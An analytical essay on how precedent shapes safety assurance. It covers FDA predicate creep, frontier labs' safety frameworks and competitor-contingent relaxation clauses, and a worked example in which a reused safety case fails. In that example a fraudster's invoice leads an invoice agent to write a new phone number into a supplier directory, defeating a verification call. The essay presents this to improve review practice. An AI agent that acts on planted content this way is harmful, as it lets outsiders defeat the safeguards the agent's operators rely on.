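*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) traced the predicates, or earlier products used for comparison, of the AI devices on the FDA's list for 2024. Of 168 devices, 159 used the 510(k) route, and 155 of those had a named main predicate. There were 141 different predicates, 50 of which contained no AI. The median predicate had entered the market only 2.2 years earlier, so a typical device depends on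 comparison with a recent product that itself depended on comparison with another. Only 49 of the 168 public summaries gave both the share of sick patients the device detects and the share of healthy patients it clears. Without both figures, an outsider can't check whether a device is as accurate as its predicate.

The purpose can also change. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) examined devices cleared from 2019 to 2021 and found that the AI's task often changed from one device to the next, especially in radiology.

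Older products show how long these chains can get. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* covers 77 meshes cleared between 2013 and 2015. Most cited one predicate, but tracing those predicates back through their own predicates shows that the median mesh had 33 ancestors over about seven generations, and one mesh had 165.

Small differences between devices can add up over so many generations. Suppose the first device in a chain detects 95 of every 100 strokes, and a regulator treats a new device as equivalent if it detects no more than two fewer than its predicate. After seven steps, a device that detects 81 can pass, although the regulator would have rejected it in a direct comparison with the first. At 2.2 years a step, this would take about 15 years. Critics call this kind of problem predicate creep. A chain can also pass a fault from one device to the next. *Identification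 of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* cites an estimate that about 4.3% of devices name a predicate that its maker has recalled.

The evidence of harm from AI devices is still thin. The 2023 study found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI. Kim overstates the case in describing 510(k) as having no requirement for testing, because the FDA often asks for performance data. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* says more precisely that the route does not require manufacturers to test devices prospectively on people. *PROACTIVE-AI*, which builds on the same recall data, reports significantly more recalls per device among those without any published clinical validation. This supports the critics, although companies that validate their devices may also be more careful in other ways.

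A frontier developer uses the same reasoning when it argues that a new model is no more dangerous than its last one. The developer can prevent the drift by comparing each model with a fixed limit as well as with its predecessor.

### The race to the top

Part of Anthropic's strategy is to get other companies to copy its responsible practices. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and something like market pressure makes others adopt it. His main example is recruitment. When someone joins because Anthropic is known for a certain practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. After a few recruits do this, he writes, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have the same effect.

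Commitments to embedded evaluators spread in roughly this way. Soon after Anthropic made its commitment in September 2026, Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, and before the end of the month the White House accord recommended similar steps for the industry. It is hard to say how much of this was imitation, since the attack on Hugging Face had already given developers a reason to accept more scrutiny. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, says the companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised because they have intellectual property to protect.

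The main objection from thezvi is that Anthropic competes to build superintelligence partly so that others will follow its safety practices, but this also encourages them to compete harder on superintelligence. That might be a good trade if Anthropic's practices were sufficient, but thezvi considers them "still woefully inadequate". Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but defends it because a leading company has more influence. He also says the race to the top on safety works to some extent for a company that isn't ahead, which thezvi takes as evidence that Anthropic doesn't need the lead.

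thezvi also worries that applicants may praise a practice only because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of its importance. Even sincere recruits can only reward what they can see. An applicant can compare two published safety frameworks but not two internal monitoring systems, so a company has less reason to copy the better monitoring system.

### How far copying alone could go

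Even if an AI company perfectly copied its best rival, its safety framework would still fall well short of what safer industries expect, according to a study by researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave more credit for a firm commitment than for a statement of what the company "may" do.

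Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would reach by adopting the best existing provision on every criterion.

| Area | Median company | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 49% | 75% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 41% | 54% |
| Finding risks | 16% | 32% | 47% |
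| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 28% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% | 54% |

A company that imitated the others perfectly would therefore triple the median score but still fall 46 points short of full marks. On some criteria there is almost nothing to copy. No company scored above 10% for setting a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as the share of attempts to trick the model that may succeed. METR found safeguards for released models in all twelve frameworks, so including them has spread much more widely than setting measurable targets for them.

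The scores measure only what a company promises in writing, not whether it keeps the promise or has set its thresholds sensibly. Sixteen of the 65 best provisions came from companies outside the leading five. These companies may find ambitious promises easier to make because their models are less capable. SaferAI had helped one of them, G42, with its framework, which came third.

Banks and nuclear operators have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades, so an AI company can copy these arrangements now. But there is no established method it could copy for deciding how much risk of a catastrophe from AI is acceptable.

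### How precedent lowers the bar

A company may also lower its safety requirements because a competitor has weaker ones. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". OpenAI reasoned that a careless release elsewhere could increase the danger and reduce how much of it OpenAI's own safeguards could prevent.

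By May 2025, Anthropic's policy had a similar clause, under which the company might lower its safeguards if another developer's carelessness made Anthropic's own contribution to the risk small. It would then press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind's previous framework had no such provision, but the third version lets the company consider how much risk its model adds to what competitors have already released. All three companies faced the same competition, so the similarity does not prove that any of them copied the others.

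Each clause is reasonable on its own, but the combination is worrying. If ten developers relax their safeguards in turn, each raising the total risk by 5% and judging that increase not meaningful, the total risk rises by 63%. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the careless developer helps only a little, because it lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards until they are just better than that developer's. Public acknowledgement is the more valuable condition, since it at least lets outsiders count the adjustments.

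In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause on its own if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. Amodei gave a related reason in November, saying that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

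This argument has some force, because a pause protects nobody if it merely hands the lead to a less careful company. But the old pledge was also a precedent that legislators and other developers could cite. Amodei still says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. thezvi replies that Amodei has not explained how he would find out. Amodei's commitment gives outsiders nothing to check, unlike a pledge to stop when safeguards fail a stated test.

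Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining the change at length, but they found no such explanation for some other revisions. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on hacking tests. The final framework, published in August, omitted them. Without an explanation from xAI, an outsider cannot tell whether the company had learned that the thresholds were wrong or found them inconvenient. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a justification when they make a material change to their frameworks, which should make unexplained revisions harder.

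### A safety case copied to a second system

Precedent can mislead even when nobody wants to lower the standard. Suppose the invoice agent has worked well at one firm for a year, and the seller offers a second firm a new version, supported by the same safety case. The model and the clerk's job are the same. The only difference is that the new version also keeps the supplier directory up to date, which saves the clerk an hour a week.

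The original safety case dealt with fraud by having the clerk telephone the supplier before approving new bank details, but it did not specify where the clerk should find the number. At the first firm, the number came from a directory that only the clerk could edit, which seemed too obvious to write down. At the second firm, a fraudster sends an invoice with new bank details and a new telephone number, and the agent enters both. The clerk calls the new number, and the fraudster confirms the change.

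Suppose 1 invoice in 10,000 is a fraud of this kind, and the agent accepts half of them as genuine. If the telephone call stops 19 in 20 of those, the first firm pays 1 fraudulent invoice in every 400,000 invoices, well within the claimed limit of 1 in 100,000. At the second firm the call stops none, so the rate is 1 in 20,000, five times the limit. Yet everything the seller copied is still true. The agent passed its 40,000 test invoices, the clerk caught 188 of 200 planted errors, and the agent still cannot release a payment.

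A reviewer should therefore ask the seller some questions that the case itself will not prompt:

- What can the new system read, change or send that the old one could not, and who can now use it?
- What does each safeguard rely on, and could the agent or an outsider alter that?
- Which evidence did you collect again on the new system?

The reviewer should list the differences before reading the case, because a well-written case draws attention to the risks its author thought of. If a difference doesn't affect any line of the case, the reviewer should look for an unwritten assumption. Here the reviewer could also send the second firm a harmless fake invoice with a new telephone number and see who gets the call.

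Patients died from a mistake like this in the 1980s. Kim attributes the deaths to software that the manufacturer of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, reused from an earlier machine without fully checking that it suited the new one. The earlier machine had physical interlocks that blocked a dangerous beam and so hid a fault in the software. Its good record was therefore evidence about the software and the interlocks together. The Therac-25 relied on the software alone and gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987.

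A frontier developer could go wrong by reusing a chatbot's safety case for a model whose weights anyone can download. The chatbot's case may depend on filters and on the company's power to ban users, and neither applies to someone who runs the model on their own computer.

### Templates now or later

Some researchers want to make reuse systematic. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how to argue that a model's hacking ability does not pose an unacceptable risk. The developer describes how a model might contribute to an attack, chooses test tasks that stand in for the difficult steps, and connects the results to a claim about the risk. Lee and colleagues would build whole cases from reusable modules, with patterns for recurring problems such as a system that keeps changing.

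Templates would make cases easier to compare, because a reviewer who knows where each developer must state its assumptions can quickly see who has left them out. They would also reduce the cost for small companies and set a minimum standard for cases. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) adds that a pattern can prompt a team to think about a problem early in a project, but warns that patterns usually come from a group of similar cases and may not suit other kinds of system.

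People who would rather wait before setting a template fear that an early one will last too long. The FDA still puts AI devices into product categories that predate them, and Kim finds that the five largest, which hold nearly half of all AI devices, have no special requirements for AI. Comparing new products with existing ones also favours familiar designs. Almarie and colleagues report a median review time of 151 days for 510(k) devices and 372 days for devices reviewed through De Novo, the route for those without a suitable predicate. A manufacturer with a new and possibly safer design therefore has a reason to make it resemble an old one. A template based on the leading AI developers' methods could similarly favour them over a newcomer with a better method.

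A template can also help a reluctant company game the review, because it shows exactly what reviewers want to see. But such a company can write a misleading case without a template, and a reviewer may then take longer to notice what is missing. The risk of gaming is a reason to check the evidence behind each answer, whether or not there is a template.

Going by SaferAI's scores, it may make sense to standardise some parts of a safety case before others. A regulator could reasonably require a common format for governance now, including who may halt a release and who checks that decision, because good examples exist and most companies have not adopted them. It could also require a section on users, access, tools and differences from any earlier case. Risk limits and test methods are less mature, and a template that fixed them now might lock in poor ones. If a regulator needs to include them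 in the meantime, it can give those parts of the template an expiry date, so that they lapse unless it decides to renew them.

An experiment could show whether templates help reviewers. Researchers would write safety cases that each contain a planted flaw, put half of them into a template, leave the rest free-form, and assign them to reviewers at random. If reviewers found the flaw in 50% of the free-form cases and 70% of the templated ones, about 93 cases of each kind would give the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The cases should include hazards that the template's writers did not foresee, because a template is most likely to hinder reviewers on those.

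Evidence about lock-in will take longer to collect. Regulators would have to record which earlier case each new one relies on, then compare the incident rates of systems near the start of a chain of cases with those of systems several generations later. If the later systems did worse at the same task, reviewers should require fresh evidence after a set number of generations. If they did no worse, the argument for waiting would be much weaker.
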